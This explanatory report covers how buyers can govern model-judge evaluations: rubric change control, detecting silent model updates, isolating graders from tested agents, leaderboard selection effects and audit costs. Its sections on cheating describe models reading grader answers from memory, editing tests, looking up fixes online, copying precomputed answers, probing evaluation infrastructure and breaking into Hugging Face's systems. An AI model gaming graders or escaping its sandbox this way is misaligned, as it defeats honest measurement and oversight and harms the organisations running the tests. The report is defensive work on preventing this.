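Suppose a product manager wants to add this rule to the rubric: "Do not deduct points for information that the customer can reach through a link in the reply." This is sensible because customers dislike long replies. But the favoured supplier links to the returns policy in nearly every reply, and its competitors rarely do. The coat reply, which doesn't mention who pays the postage, would have its score raised from 6 to 7.

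NIST's *SP 800-53, Rev. 5*, a general catalogue of security controls for information systems, contains most of what a buyer needs to handle this request. Under its principle of least privilege, people and the programs acting for them get only the access their tasks require. The manager can therefore edit a test copy of the rubric but not the live one. To change the live one, the manager files a request with the exact wording, the reason and the expected effect on scores.

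Someone other than the person proposing a change to the judge has to approve it. Separation of duties divides a task between people so that nobody can abuse their access without an accomplice. For important changes, NIST also describes dual authorisation, in which two qualified people must both approve, and suggests rotating the role to make collusion harder. The approver should have no stake in the result, which rules out the manager's own team and anyone whose bonus depends on a supplier's ranking. It can be hard to find someone who is both neutral and qualified. A colleague from finance may have no preference between suppliers but not know how often customers follow links, so the buyer may need one approver for independence and another for expertise.

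The approvers need to see what the rule does before they decide. NIST recommends testing changes in a separate environment and looking for malice as well as mistakes. The buyer could keep a fixed set of 2,000 stored replies, 20 from each supplier, and have the judge score them under both the old rubric and the new one. Human disagreement about quality doesn't affect the result, because the rerun compares each reply only with itself. If the difference between a reply's two scores has a standard deviation of one point, the rerun has about an 88% chance of revealing a one-point gain for a single supplier, at the same strict false-alarm level as the audits by supplier. The human audit needed 6,900 reviews for an 80% chance. But the rerun reveals only what the edit changes, so it misses any bias the old rubric already had.

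In this case, it would show the favoured supplier gaining almost a point and the others almost nothing. The rule may still be right, because replies with links may serve customers better. Someone has to read a sample of the affected replies to find out.

Better overall numbers are not enough to approve a change. In an early version of Wahi's system, the model that rewrote instructions replaced a judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge's answers no longer contained scores, so the grading code gave every item a 3 by default. A constant 3 was closer to the reference scores than the judge's usual 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 points to 0.92 and the system adopted the placeholder. A person found the mistake later. The results of a rerun should therefore also include the number of the judge's answers that the grading code couldn't read.

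Wahi now lets mechanical checks overrule a model's approval, but never the reverse. Over about fifty rounds of editing, the automatic checks rejected or reversed 13 changes, six of them because the pass rate had dropped. The 13 include the placeholder, which Wahi says a person caught, so the count may overstate what the automatic checks caught.

Once the approvers agree, software computes a hash of the rubric, prompt, examples, settings and grading code. A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents. Changing a comma in the rubric produces a completely different hash, and finding another text with the same hash is practically impossible. The buyer stores the hashes with the approval and labels every verdict with the version that produced it.

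Software then replaces the live rubric with the approved one, so neither the manager nor the approvers do it by hand. Before each batch of verdicts, the grading code recomputes the hashes and stops if they differ from the approved ones. The buyer keeps the previous version in case it has to revert, and records the release date so that nobody unknowingly averages scores from two rubrics. Engineers who maintain the release software could bypass these controls, so changes to that software need the same approval.

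The request, the test results, the approvals and the release go into a log that the editor cannot alter. NIST recommends keeping logs on a physically separate system or on write-once media, and having different people manage the logs and the access rights. Including the hash of the previous entry in each log entry takes little effort and makes tampering evident. If someone later changes an entry, its hash no longer matches the copy in the next entry. An administrator who controls the whole log could recompute every later hash, so the buyer should send the latest hash to somebody outside the company each day.

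The log also needs enough detail about the verdicts. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had pairs of model judges debate their verdicts, and in one pairing accuracy rose by 31.7 percentage points between the first round and the last. But their software recorded only the verdicts, not the judges' full answers or whether it could read them, and it counted any unreadable first-round answer as a vote for option A. The researchers reported that they could not tell how much of the gain came from the debate and how much from misread answers.

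### What the record proves

The record shows the link rule's exact wording, when it took effect, and which accounts requested, approved and released it. Digital signatures make these facts hard to deny. But they don't show whether the manager or someone else with the manager's password used the manager's account, or whether the two approvers had agreed beforehand to help the supplier.

The record also does not show that an approved change is harmless. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* reports that rubric edits which passed benchmark validation lowered a judge's agreement with the reference outside that benchmark by up to 27.9 percentage points on harmlessness, and that validating on a second benchmark did not reduce this largest drop. The buyer's 2,000 stored replies are also a benchmark, so a rule that does no damage on them may still do a lot on a kind of question that the set lacks. It would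 help to draw the set from recent replies, replace part of it every month and order extra human reviews in the first weeks after each release.

If reviewers find that a supplier's scores have been too high since 12 March, the buyer can check the record to see what changed that day. The buyer can also use the record to calculate the disagreement rate separately for each version of the judge.

### When the provider can change the judge

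A hosted model runs on its provider's machines, so the buyer cannot compute a hash of it. The usual substitute is version pinning: requesting a specific version of the model instead of whatever the provider currently offers under a general name. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) notes that a provider may still change the software and hardware behind the service, or the model itself, for example to block a newly discovered way around its safety rules. *Silent Updates* (2026) adds that the model described in compliance documents may not be the one customers get.

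Researchers have developed several ways to detect such changes from outside. *You've Changed* (2025) works from the text a model generates, so it needs only ordinary access. The test text is fairly generic, and the method cannot determine whether a change in the model caused a change in a customer's application.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* uses more detailed data. Before writing each token (a word or part of a word), a language model gives every possible next token a probability, and some services report the logarithms of these probabilities. The values vary a little even when the model stays the same, so checking whether they are equal would cause false alarms. With basic statistics, however, the researchers could detect changes as small as a single step of further training. Only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, returned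 the necessary data.

The method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* needs only the model's answers. It first looks for prompts for which the model gives two possible next tokens almost equal probability. When the service runs with little randomness, even a tiny change in the model can noticeably shift its answers to these prompts. The researchers report that the method costs a thirtieth as much as alternatives, which makes continuous monitoring more practical.

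Detectors this sensitive could raise an alarm after a routine software update as well as after a change that favours one supplier, and routine updates are surely much more common. After an alarm, the buyer still has to rerun its fixed set and compare the scores by supplier. It could instead skip the detectors and rerun the set every week, which would add 2,000 verdicts to the regular 700,000. Neither approach is safe against a determined provider, who might recognise the repeated replies and send them to the old model. A rerun would also miss a judge that rewards a secret phrase if none of the stored replies contains it.

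Upgrades that the provider announces also need testing. Yang and colleagues kept the responses fixed and replaced only the judge. None of their nine comparisons between successive releases of MiniMax's M2 models showed a statistically significant improvement. Moving from the smallest Qwen3 judge to the next size up raised accuracy on one difficult set from 46.3% to 61.7%, but on another set the largest Qwen3 judge was no better than the smallest. A new version should therefore go through the same approval as a new rubric, even if the provider considers it much better.

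Financial auditors have a similar problem when a company hands part of its bookkeeping to an outside firm. PCAOB's *AS 2201*, a standard from the US body that oversees the auditors of listed companies, allows auditors to use a report by the outside firm's own auditor. A report that describes the firm's controls without testing them doesn't show that the controls work, and an old report may require further checks. A buyer could ask its model provider for a report based on tests of its controls over model changes. Under the standard, the customer can also redo some of the work itself, as the buyer's reviewers do when they re-judge verdicts.

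The buyer avoids most of these difficulties if it downloads a model and runs it on its own machines, where it can hash the parameters. A downloaded judge need not be much worse than a hosted one. In Zhou and colleagues' bias tests, the downloadable DeepSeek-R1 did nearly as well as the hosted Claude-3.7-Sonnet. But the buyer's own engineers can alter a downloaded model, so the file needs the same protection as the rubric.

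### When the owner has a stake in the result

Suppose the buyer sets up its own customer-service team and enters it in the ranking. The head of evaluation now reports to an executive who wants that team to win. Approvals and logs help little, because the executive can choose the approvers. The PCAOB lists management override and collusion among the limitations of all internal controls. AI developers who publish scores for their own models are in much the same position.

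The buyer could hand the evaluation to an outside custodian, who holds the rubric, the prompt and the test items, runs the judge and signs the results. The buyer can then propose changes but not make them. The custodian should also record every run, because a buyer who can repeat the evaluation ten times and publish the best result doesn't need to tamper with the judge. Readers must then trust the custodian instead of the buyer, but the buyer presumably pays the custodian and can replace it.

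An easier measure is to publish a hash of the rubric and the other components before anyone submits a reply. Afterwards, an outsider with access to the files can check that they match the hash. To stop competitors from guessing a short rubric by hashing likely versions, the owner first adds a long random string to the file. A match shows that the owner did not change the files after seeing the results, but the rubric may have favoured the in-house team from the start.

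Attested hardware goes further by giving outsiders evidence of what ran on the owner's machine. Some processors can run a program in a protected area of memory, designed so that the machine's owner cannot read or alter it. Here, the program would include the judge and the rubric. The processor computes a hash of the program as it loads and signs the hash with a key that only the chip holds. The program attaches the signed hash to its results. An outsider verifies the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the hash with the published one. If both checks succeed, the published judge, rubric and code very probably produced the scores.

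Outsiders then have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and security researchers have found flaws in such chips. The signature covers only what happens inside the protected memory, so if the owner feeds in polished replies that its team never sent to customers, the hardware will still certify their scores. The protection also takes some computing time, and a buyer would have to measure the slowdown on its own judge.

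### Rubrics with many editors

A large company may have dozens of people refining rubrics every week. Requiring two approvals for every small edit would slow them down and might lead approvers to stop reading the changes. It makes more sense to let everyone edit test copies and restrict only the releases. NIST likewise recommends managing test and live systems separately, because testing needs flexibility and live systems need stability. The buyer can also divide the rubric so that the returns team can edit only the returns criteria, while changes to the shared part need two approvals. People change jobs, so NIST advises checking regularly whether they still need their access.

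Small edits can add up. Suppose someone makes ten edits, each raising the favoured supplier's score by a tenth of a point. If the buyer compares each version only with the one before it, the chance that any of the ten raises an alarm is about 2%. Comparing the latest version with the one from before the first edit raises that chance to 88%. The buyer should keep an old rubric as a fixed reference and rerun it regularly.

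Some of the editors may be programs. In Wahi's system, one model diagnoses the errors, another drafts a change to the instructions and a third reviews the draft. Only a coordinating agent can apply the change, after the mechanical checks, so a single misbehaving model among the three cannot complete a change. Wahi acknowledges that the reviewing model has the usual weaknesses of a model judge. The coordinator is the component most worth protecting because it has the access that the others lack.

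### Text that suppliers write

Suppliers have to keep write access to the replies, and one might even ask the judge for full marks in its reply. The buyer can at least store a hash of each reply on arrival, so that nobody can later swap in a better version for the reviewers undetected.

It can also control how much of the reply the judge sees. If layout isn't among the criteria, converting every reply to plain text keeps formatting from affecting the score. Removing suppliers' names prevents the judge from favouring a name. Length and tone can still affect the score, because they are part of the reply. Suppliers can learn which tone scores well by comparing their scores. Giving them a monthly average instead of a score for every reply makes this harder, though honest suppliers would also learn less about how to improve.

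### Whether a locked judge needs fewer tests

Financial auditors may test some automated controls less often if the company protects them well. Software that calculates interest, for example, isn't prone to human lapses, so under *AS 2201* an auditor can test it once to establish a baseline. The auditor need not repeat the test the next year if the program hasn't changed and the company's general controls over program changes, access and computer operations are effective. The auditor must keep testing those general controls. PCAOB calls this strategy benchmarking, which is unrelated to AI benchmarks.

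A buyer that runs its own judge could meet these conditions with approvals, hashes and logs. The strategy carries over well to the grading code. Code that averages a month's scores does the same calculation whatever the replies contain, so the buyer can test it thoroughly once and afterwards check only that its hash hasn't changed. PCAOB points out that an interest calculation also depends on a table of rates, which someone could alter without touching the program. The buyer would likewise have to protect the weights in its monthly average.

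It does not apply well to the verdicts. A few test cases can show that an interest program applies the right formula, which is the same for every account of that kind. A judge has no comparable formula, and the error rate from a human audit applies only to the kinds of replies that suppliers were writing at the time. Suppose the judge gives an undeserved point to any reply that ends with an apology. In January, 1% of one supplier's replies do. By June the supplier has noticed, and 60% do. The inflation of its average score has grown from 0.01 points to 0.6, even though every hash still matches.

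The PCAOB's standard covers a simple version of this problem with the example of a control designed for a file with only positive amounts, which would stop working once negative amounts appeared. Auditors therefore have to re-establish the baseline after a while and consider how serious an error would be and whether the control is sensitive to conditions that may have changed. A judge's inputs change every day, and the people who write them benefit from finding its weaknesses.

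A hosted judge doesn't meet even the basic conditions for benchmarking. The PCAOB considers benchmarking especially effective for purchased software that is unlikely to change, for instance because the vendor doesn't let customers modify the code. The buyer of a hosted judge can't edit it either, but the provider can, and the buyer has no sure way to verify that the provider hasn't.

A buyer that runs its own judge could track the length, layout and topics of incoming replies and order a new human audit when these change. This would catch the apologies only if the buyer had also chosen to count them.

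## Keeping tests and grading code away from the systems being tested

Approvals and hashes stop people from quietly changing a rubric, but a supplier can gain a lot just by reading it. Suppose the buyer runs a monthly qualifying test for suppliers whose replies come from software agents. Each agent works on the buyer's machine, where it reads 300 stored customer questions, looks up orders in a copy of the shop's database and saves its replies in a folder. A model judge then scores the replies. If the agent can open the folder that holds the rubric, it can tailor its replies to the rubric. If it can write to the folder that holds the scores, it can raise its own scores. A supplier that has seen the questions beforehand can prepare the replies by hand.

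The buyer therefore has to control what suppliers learn before the test, what their agents can reach during it, and how often they may try again.

### What models do when they can reach the answers or the grader

In 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched the records of its past tests for cheating. Hamin and Edelman, who reported the results, distinguish solution contamination, where a model finds information that gives away the answer, from grader gaming, where it exploits a gap in the automatic scoring to get a high score without doing the intended task.

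Two other testers have published cheating rates. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, tested OpenAI's o3 model and described its behaviour in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In security tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), every model examined tried to break the rules. AISI describes these tests in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the percentages.

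| Source | Test | What counted | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamin and Edelman | Cybench (security puzzles) | Succeeding with an answer found online | 0.3% |
| Hamin and Edelman | SWE-bench Verified | Succeeding after reading a newer version of the code | 0.1% |
| Hamin and Edelman | SWE-bench Verified | Succeeding by disabling checks or tailoring code to the tests | 0.2% |
| Hamin and Edelman | CVE-Bench (software vulnerabilities) | Succeeding by crashing the server instead of using the specified vulnerability | 4.8% |
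| METR | HCAST, o3 only | Exploits, including failed ones | 0.7% |
| METR | RE-Bench, o3 only | Exploits, including failed ones | about 30% |
| The Decoder | AISI's security tests, five models | Attempts to cheat | 7.8% to 14.1% |

The CAISI figures count only successes, so they are not comparable with the others. All the figures may be too low because the testers relied partly on automatic reviewers, which miss cases.

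An average over several models can also hide a larger effect on one of them. CAISI found that o4-mini had passed five SWE-bench Verified tasks with code tailored to the tests, and it found no such cases among the other four models. The rate was only 0.2% across all five models, but it was 1% for o4-mini, which had 498 tasks, and that is enough to move it up a place in a close ranking.

The gap between METR's two figures may arise because o3 could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench. This made the function easier to bypass and may have prompted the model to try. But METR adds that the RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and that the software around the model differed.

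Telling a model not to cheat is a poor substitute for restricting access. METR tried adding various instructions to one task, including one not to cheat, and ran each version 20 times. The instructions had almost no effect, and o3 still planned an exploit in most runs. People who did METR's tasks could earn more money for a better score, but METR knows of only one case in which a person cheated in this way.

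### Public, semi-private and private questions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests AI models with puzzles, groups the puzzles by who can see them. Anyone can download the public ones. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) also lists 120 semi-private and 120 private puzzles for the second version of the benchmark.

ARC Prize uses the semi-private set to test commercial models. These run on their providers' machines, so the providers receive the questions. The providers must agree not to keep any data, and ARC Prize doesn't let the models search the web, since a search could leak a question. These arrangements stop a provider from preparing for the questions before the first test. After that, ARC Prize relies on the provider to keep its promise, and it acknowledges that some questions may leak over time. It releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year, partly for this reason.

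Only a few trusted people can see the private set, which ARC Prize uses for its competition. According to ARC Prize (2025), teams saw their scores on the semi-private set during the contest, but the organisers scored entries on the private set only once, after the contest had closed. This prevents a team from learning through repeated attempts. In the buyer's test, a supplier that gets its exact score after every attempt can change one rule in its agent at a time and keep each change that raises the score. After a few hundred attempts, the agent may fit these 300 questions very well but be no better with real customers. A limit of one attempt a month makes this impractical, unless the supplier registers under several names.

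ARC Prize also looks for leaks by comparing models' scores on the public and semi-private sets. People can train on the public tasks, so if semi-private scores catch up with public ones, the semi-private tasks may have leaked too. A small leak would be hard to detect this way. If ten of the 120 semi-private tasks leaked to a model that would otherwise solve half of the set, its score would rise by about four points, but the choice of tasks alone gives such a score a margin of error of about nine points either way.

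Even when the questions are secret, a supplier can learn the judge's preferences from its ordinary monthly scores and use them on questions it has never seen.

### Grading after the run, in a separate place

In one of METR's tests, o3 had to write a fast program for a calculation. Instead of doing the calculation, its program searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the grader had already computed, and returned that. This was possible because the program and the grader were running together, so keeping the test questions secret would not have prevented it.

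The buyer can avoid this by grading only after the agent has finished. It starts the agent in a container, a closed-off environment on the machine, which holds the questions and the copy of the database but no rubric, model answers or earlier scores. When the agent is done, the buyer stops every process the agent started, sets up a clean environment from a trusted copy, preferably on another machine, and moves only the replies into it. *AutoformBench* (2026), a test of formal mathematics, works similarly. Its software copies only one file and one folder from the agent's workspace and takes everything else from the original benchmark, so changes the agent made elsewhere have no effect.

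A model judge needs a few more precautions. In *sudo L7* (2026), a test of coding agents with a model as the grader, the software copies the rubric into the container only after the agent's turn has ended. The grader ignores any instruction files the agent left behind. The software reads the grade directly from the grader's output, rather than from a file the agent could have changed, and checks the grader's hash.

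These steps prevent an agent from reading the rubric, replacing the grader or overwriting its score, but the agent's replies still have to reach the judge. A reply can contain a sentence addressed to the judge, so *sudo L7* puts markers around the agent's material to keep the judge from taking it for instructions. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) also warns about damaged files that exploit a fault in the program that opens them. The buyer can reduce that risk by accepting only plain text of a limited length.

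There is some direct evidence that simple barriers work. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI found that all five models edited the test files in at least one task, for example to change the expected result. None of these edits succeeded, because the scoring system restores the original tests before grading.

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) measured the combined effect of several barriers. Thirteen models did tasks such as cleaning data and searching logs. In the ordinary version, the grading scripts and some auxiliary data were in the model's workspace, as in many public benchmarks. In one task, o3 found a file of precomputed answers and copied them. In the protected version, the software checked each step, varied the intermediate results, rejected malformed output, protected the grading files and removed files that the model didn't need.

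The share of runs with an exploit fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved hardly changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Used alone, stricter boundaries around the grading reduced exploits by 41.5% and removing files reduced them by 36.9%, so a buyer would need both.

The fall from 6.5% to 0.8% partly reflects how Thaman counted. Opening the folder of precomputed answers counted as an exploit, and the protected version no longer had that folder. The automatic rules could also miss a new kind of exploit that the barriers encouraged. Exploits became more common on harder versions of the tasks, rising from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from zero to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the second increase was too small to be significant by itself. If the buyer tests its barriers only on easy questions, it may conclude that its suppliers' agents don't cheat.

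Another common measure is to add hidden checks that the agent can't prepare for, such as asking about an order with an unusual delivery date. These can reveal an agent that has memorised replies to the visible examples, but they may add less than one would expect. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a set of programming tasks for studying such exploits, a model judge was already very good at detecting the clear cases, and hidden tests improved detection only slightly.

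### Restricting the network

An agent with internet access may find the answers online even if the buyer's machine doesn't contain them. CAISI's *AI models can cheat on evaluations?* describes a study in which the company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers with their search tools. When Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%.

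In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Naman Jain reports a larger test by Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Its researchers ran models on SWE-bench Pro with ordinary access, then again after removing each project's change history and blocking the internet except for sites that supply software packages. Claude Opus 4.8's score at its highest setting fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one percentage point.

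A model that reviewed the records judged that Opus 4.8 had looked up the fix in 63% of its successes, or about 55 of every 100 tasks. Its score fell by only 14 points when access was restricted to prevent this. If the restrictions blocked every lookup, Opus 4.8 could solve roughly three-quarters of the tasks where it had looked up the fix without that help. The number of runs in which a model cheated may therefore greatly overstate how much cheating raised its score. To measure that increase, the buyer has to repeat the test with access closed.

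Closing access also changed the ranking. On a related test with several programming languages, Composer 2.5 dropped from ninth to last among 18 combinations of model and setting. Cursor has a commercial interest in this result because it promotes its own benchmark, which uses unpublished code. But Cursor's own model had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, which makes the result more believable.

Cutting off internet access altogether would make some tests unrealistic. CAISI found that models had used the internet most often to install software. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, its coding tests now run offline, while its security tests allow software installation and access to a list of approved sites. An approved site may still contain an answer, and network rules don't remove answers that a model memorised in training or that someone left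 on the machine. CAISI once left the solution to a puzzle in a configuration file, and agents found it.

The conflict is greatest for agents whose task is to search the web. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three degrees of leakage. In the mildest, the search results include web addresses that name the benchmark. In the next, the agent finds material about the question that narrows the search, and in the worst, it finds the answer itself. A tester who can't block the web can at least look for signs of leakage and report the score without the affected questions.

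### When isolation fails

Barriers sometimes have gaps that nobody notices when setting them up. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a test of how coding agents use memory, describes an audit of its own system, which found that agents could read files outside their assigned folder, including the hidden answers. The developers had no evidence that any agent had done so. They then kept the answers out of the container and made the software record a failure instead of continuing whenever isolation was unavailable. The paper also states that the network remained open and that a future debugging change could expose the answers again.

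In a more serious case, AISI set up a security test wrongly, which made the task impossible. The model kept trying to cheat and eventually tried to reach AISI's evaluation systems from an outside service, which set off a security alert. AISI writes that the attempt could have succeeded if those systems had been less secure.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had been in contact with one another when they should have been isolated, and judged that the main motive for the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

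*Who Grades the Agent?* assumes that containers and virtual machines enforce the limits set for them, although it acknowledges that agents have escaped from containers. The buyer should check this assumption. Before each monthly test, someone who didn't set up the system could log in with the agent's permissions and try to open the rubric, change a score and load a web page. If any of these attempts succeeds, or the check can't run, the test should not start. The buyer could also store a fake answer key with distinctive mistakes where the agent shouldn't be able to reach it. A reply that repeats one of those mistakes would show that the agent had reached the file, though this method would miss an agent that read the file but didn't use it.

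### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Developers can exploit repeated attempts even when people do the judging. Chatbot Arena, for example, ranks models by its visitors' votes. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies had tested several unreleased versions of a model there and published only the score of the version they released. The researchers counted 27 such versions from Meta before the release of its Llama 4 models.

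Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good, because the highest score is usually partly due to luck. If each score has a 95% interval of plus or minus 20 points, the best of 27 identical versions will score about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues tested two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them.

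LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It correctly noted that the intervals of the two scores overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. This doesn't answer the objection, because a company that can choose which score to publish benefits from that noise. LMArena's better argument is that visitors keep voting after a model's release, and these new votes gradually remove the advantage. It calculates that the advantage is about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and shrinks as more votes come in.

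Singh and colleagues' larger estimates come from a simulation and depend on their assumption about how much the versions differ. They also report the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for twenty versions in another.

If the versions really do differ, new votes won't remove the whole advantage, since the chosen version is the one voters like best. LMArena considers this selection useful because it helps companies find their best models. The software developer Simon Willison objected that LMArena had avoided the main point. In his view, companies that can hide their weaker results have a strong reason to game the system, and the public loses a useful signal of how well those companies are doing.

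The two sides also disagree about whether the rules favoured large companies. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew they could test privately. LMArena replied that it had published its policy in March 2024, that any developer could take part, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models. The researchers acknowledge that several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

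Companies that test more models also receive more of the visitors' questions. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the data. When the researchers included Arena data in a model's training, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a model judge instead of human votes, but the model judge makes the finding more relevant to a buyer who also uses one.

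Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allows companies to test several unreleased versions, see the results privately and receive the conversations. Arena now labels the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until it has received enough new votes after its release, and keeps a public list of retired models. The buyer could similarly let suppliers practise on old questions but use new ones for the test that counts, and publish how many versions each supplier tried.

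### What secrecy hides from everyone else

The buyer normally hides anything it keeps from suppliers from independent researchers too, who might have found mistakes or favouritism. OpenAI could find the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro only because it could read them. CAISI notes that when people discovered that agents could find later fixes in SWE-bench's project histories, outsiders could check how much this had affected the rankings because the logs of past entries were public. If the buyer keeps its questions, rubric and verdicts secret, a supplier that loses marks because of a faulty question can't prove it, and nobody outside can tell whether the questions suit the buyer's own customer-service team.

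The buyer can reduce this conflict by releasing the material later. For example, it could replace a third of its questions every month and publish the old ones with the replies and scores. If it had published a hash of the questions before the test, readers could check that nobody had changed them since. Critics would find errors only after those errors had affected a ranking, but the buyer could still correct the ranking. Publishing an old rubric is riskier than publishing old questions, because the next rubric will probably use much the same criteria.

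The buyer can also publish a sample of its questions straight away. CAISI suggests sharing the records for a representative subset of tasks and keeping the rest for future tests. An outsider should draw the sample at random, because the buyer could leave out embarrassing questions. Suppose the buyer has 2,000 questions and publishes 100. If 5% of the 2,000 unfairly favour the in-house team, the sample is almost certain to include at least one of them. If only 1% do, the chance is about 64%. In either case, a reader still has to recognise the problem. ARC Prize publishes replays of models' runs in its interactive games so that people can see how a model got its score.

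Some material that is too sensitive to publish can still be shared with people whom both sides trust. Thaman plans to release most of the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* openly and require an access agreement for some of the grading components and hidden data. ARC Prize has three academics review its methods and rules, and it excludes staff with an interest in a company from decisions about that company's models. The academics don't check individual results, so their review wouldn't catch an individual wrong score.

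After the July 2026 incident, OpenAI gave outside investigators more than a thousand unredacted records of its agents' activity. Redwood Research, which took part, called this an excellent precedent. The METR investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. But they needed OpenAI's staff to collect the data they asked for, and a company with more to hide could have refused. The buyer could settle access in advance by stating in its supplier contracts who may inspect the questions, rubric and logs after a complaint, and how soon it must hand them over.

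## What audits and access controls cost in money, time and delay

Reviewers' time makes up most of the cost of a human audit. Suppose the buyer has n replies to review, with k reviewers per reply, m minutes per review and an hourly wage of w. A share d of the replies also goes to an adjudicator, who takes as long as a reviewer and earns the same. The audit then costs

C = F + n(k + d)mw/60

where F is the cost of training and preparation.

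The number of minutes varies most. A customer-service reply might take 2.4 minutes to review, like a rating in the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues. Professional work takes far longer. Patwardhan and colleagues report an average of over an hour per comparison in GDPval, and 109 minutes when an expert graded a task for the first time. The 109-minute figure suits an audit better because a random sample rarely gives a reviewer the same task twice. At the median US wage for each occupation, that time costs $86. Patwardhan and colleagues think this is probably too low because the experts they recruited were highly experienced.

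The table shows the cost of the audits in the running example, assuming one reviewer per reply and excluding adjudication and training. The simple-task columns assume 2.4 minutes per review and a wage of $20 an hour.

| What the audit should detect | Reviews | Simple task: hours | Simple task: cost | Expert task: hours | Expert task: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A five-point rise in overall disagreement | 567 | 23 | $450 | 1,030 | $49,000 |
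| One favoured supplier, if reviewers object to every altered verdict | 800 | 32 | $640 | 1,450 | $69,000 |
| The same, if they object to seven in ten | 3,300 | 132 | $2,640 | 6,000 | $284,000 |
| A one-point inflation for one supplier, measured by reviewers' own scores | 6,900 | 276 | $5,520 | 12,500 | $593,000 |
| One favoured supplier, sampling all verdicts together | 32,000 | 1,280 | $25,600 | 58,000 | $2.75 million |

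Even at exactly an hour per review, the first two audits would take experts 567 and 800 hours.

The table slightly overstates the cost of auditing simple tasks, because the audits that count disagreements assume GDPval's baseline of 34%. With a baseline of 7%, the first audit needs 193 reviews and the second 300, which take 8 and 12 hours. Questions with definite answers are therefore cheaper to audit, because they need fewer reviews and each review is quicker.

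Adding reviewers quickly raises the cost of an audit. *ReplicatorBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can replicate studies in the social sciences, used three human evaluators for each stage of an agent's work. Their agreement was still only moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.591, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted a medical benchmark for Japan and had two physicians judge the same model responses. They agreed on 75.6% of the verdicts, which left about a quarter for adjudication. At that rate of disagreement, using two reviewers per reply and adjudicating their disagreements would raise the cost of the 800-reply audit from $640 to about $1,440. Having second reviewers read only a tenth of the replies would raise the cost by about an eighth and still give the buyer a rough idea of how reliable its reviewers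 are.

Training can cost nearly as much as a small audit. If ten reviewers each practise on 50 replies before the audit starts, training takes 20 hours in total and costs $400. The buyer can spread this cost over many audits, but has to pay part of it again whenever reviewers leave or the rubric changes substantially.

### What people and model judges cost in other evaluations

Hisada and colleagues budgeted an hour of physicians' time for each medical case: 30 minutes to adapt it and 15 minutes for each of two reviewers. The project came to about 80 hours and 860,000 yen, so the two reviews cost about 5,400 yen per case. These are planned times, and the physicians may have taken longer.

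In those 15 minutes, a reviewer had to decide whether a model's response met each of about 13 criteria. That is about 210 yen per criterion, which seems cheap for a specialist. But an auditor learns less from 13 verdicts on one response than from 13 verdicts on different responses, because a reviewer who misreads the one response may get several verdicts wrong.

Research replication is much more expensive to grade. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could reproduce machine-learning papers from scratch. It estimated that an expert would need 12 hours to grade one attempt, which costs $1,200 at a hypothetical $100 an hour. This may be too low, since it also reports that grading took tens of hours in preliminary experiments. A model judge based on o3-mini graded an attempt for $66 at March 2025 prices. One based on o1 cost $830 and was hardly more accurate,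 with an F₁ of 0.84 instead of 0.83.

Most of the $66 was spent on input, because the judge processed about 50 million tokens per attempt. In late 2026, Hisada and colleagues paid $28.70 for 56.1 million input tokens with Gemini 3.8 Flash, at the list price for batch jobs. At that rate, 50 million tokens would cost about $26, though the comparison is rough because the two judges may have produced different amounts of output. If the buyer's judge processes 2,000 tokens for each reply, a day's 100,000 verdicts would cost about $100, or a tenth of a cent each.

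Their main grader, Qwen3.8-27B, ran on one graphics processor in their own laboratory and produced about 7,300 verdicts an hour. It could grade the buyer's daily replies in about 14 hours if each took no longer to grade than a medical reply. It also matched the physicians' final verdicts as well as Claude Opus 5.5 did, so a buyer may not gain much from a more expensive judge.

Mathematical proofs can be cheap to grade too. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), three models graded 435 proofs for a total of $2.74, or about 0.2 cents per verdict. Experts were still needed, because they agreed with only 79% of the acceptances when at least two of the three models had to accept a proof. Requiring all three to accept it raised agreement to 89%, but the panel then failed to accept about four in ten of the proofs that experts had accepted.

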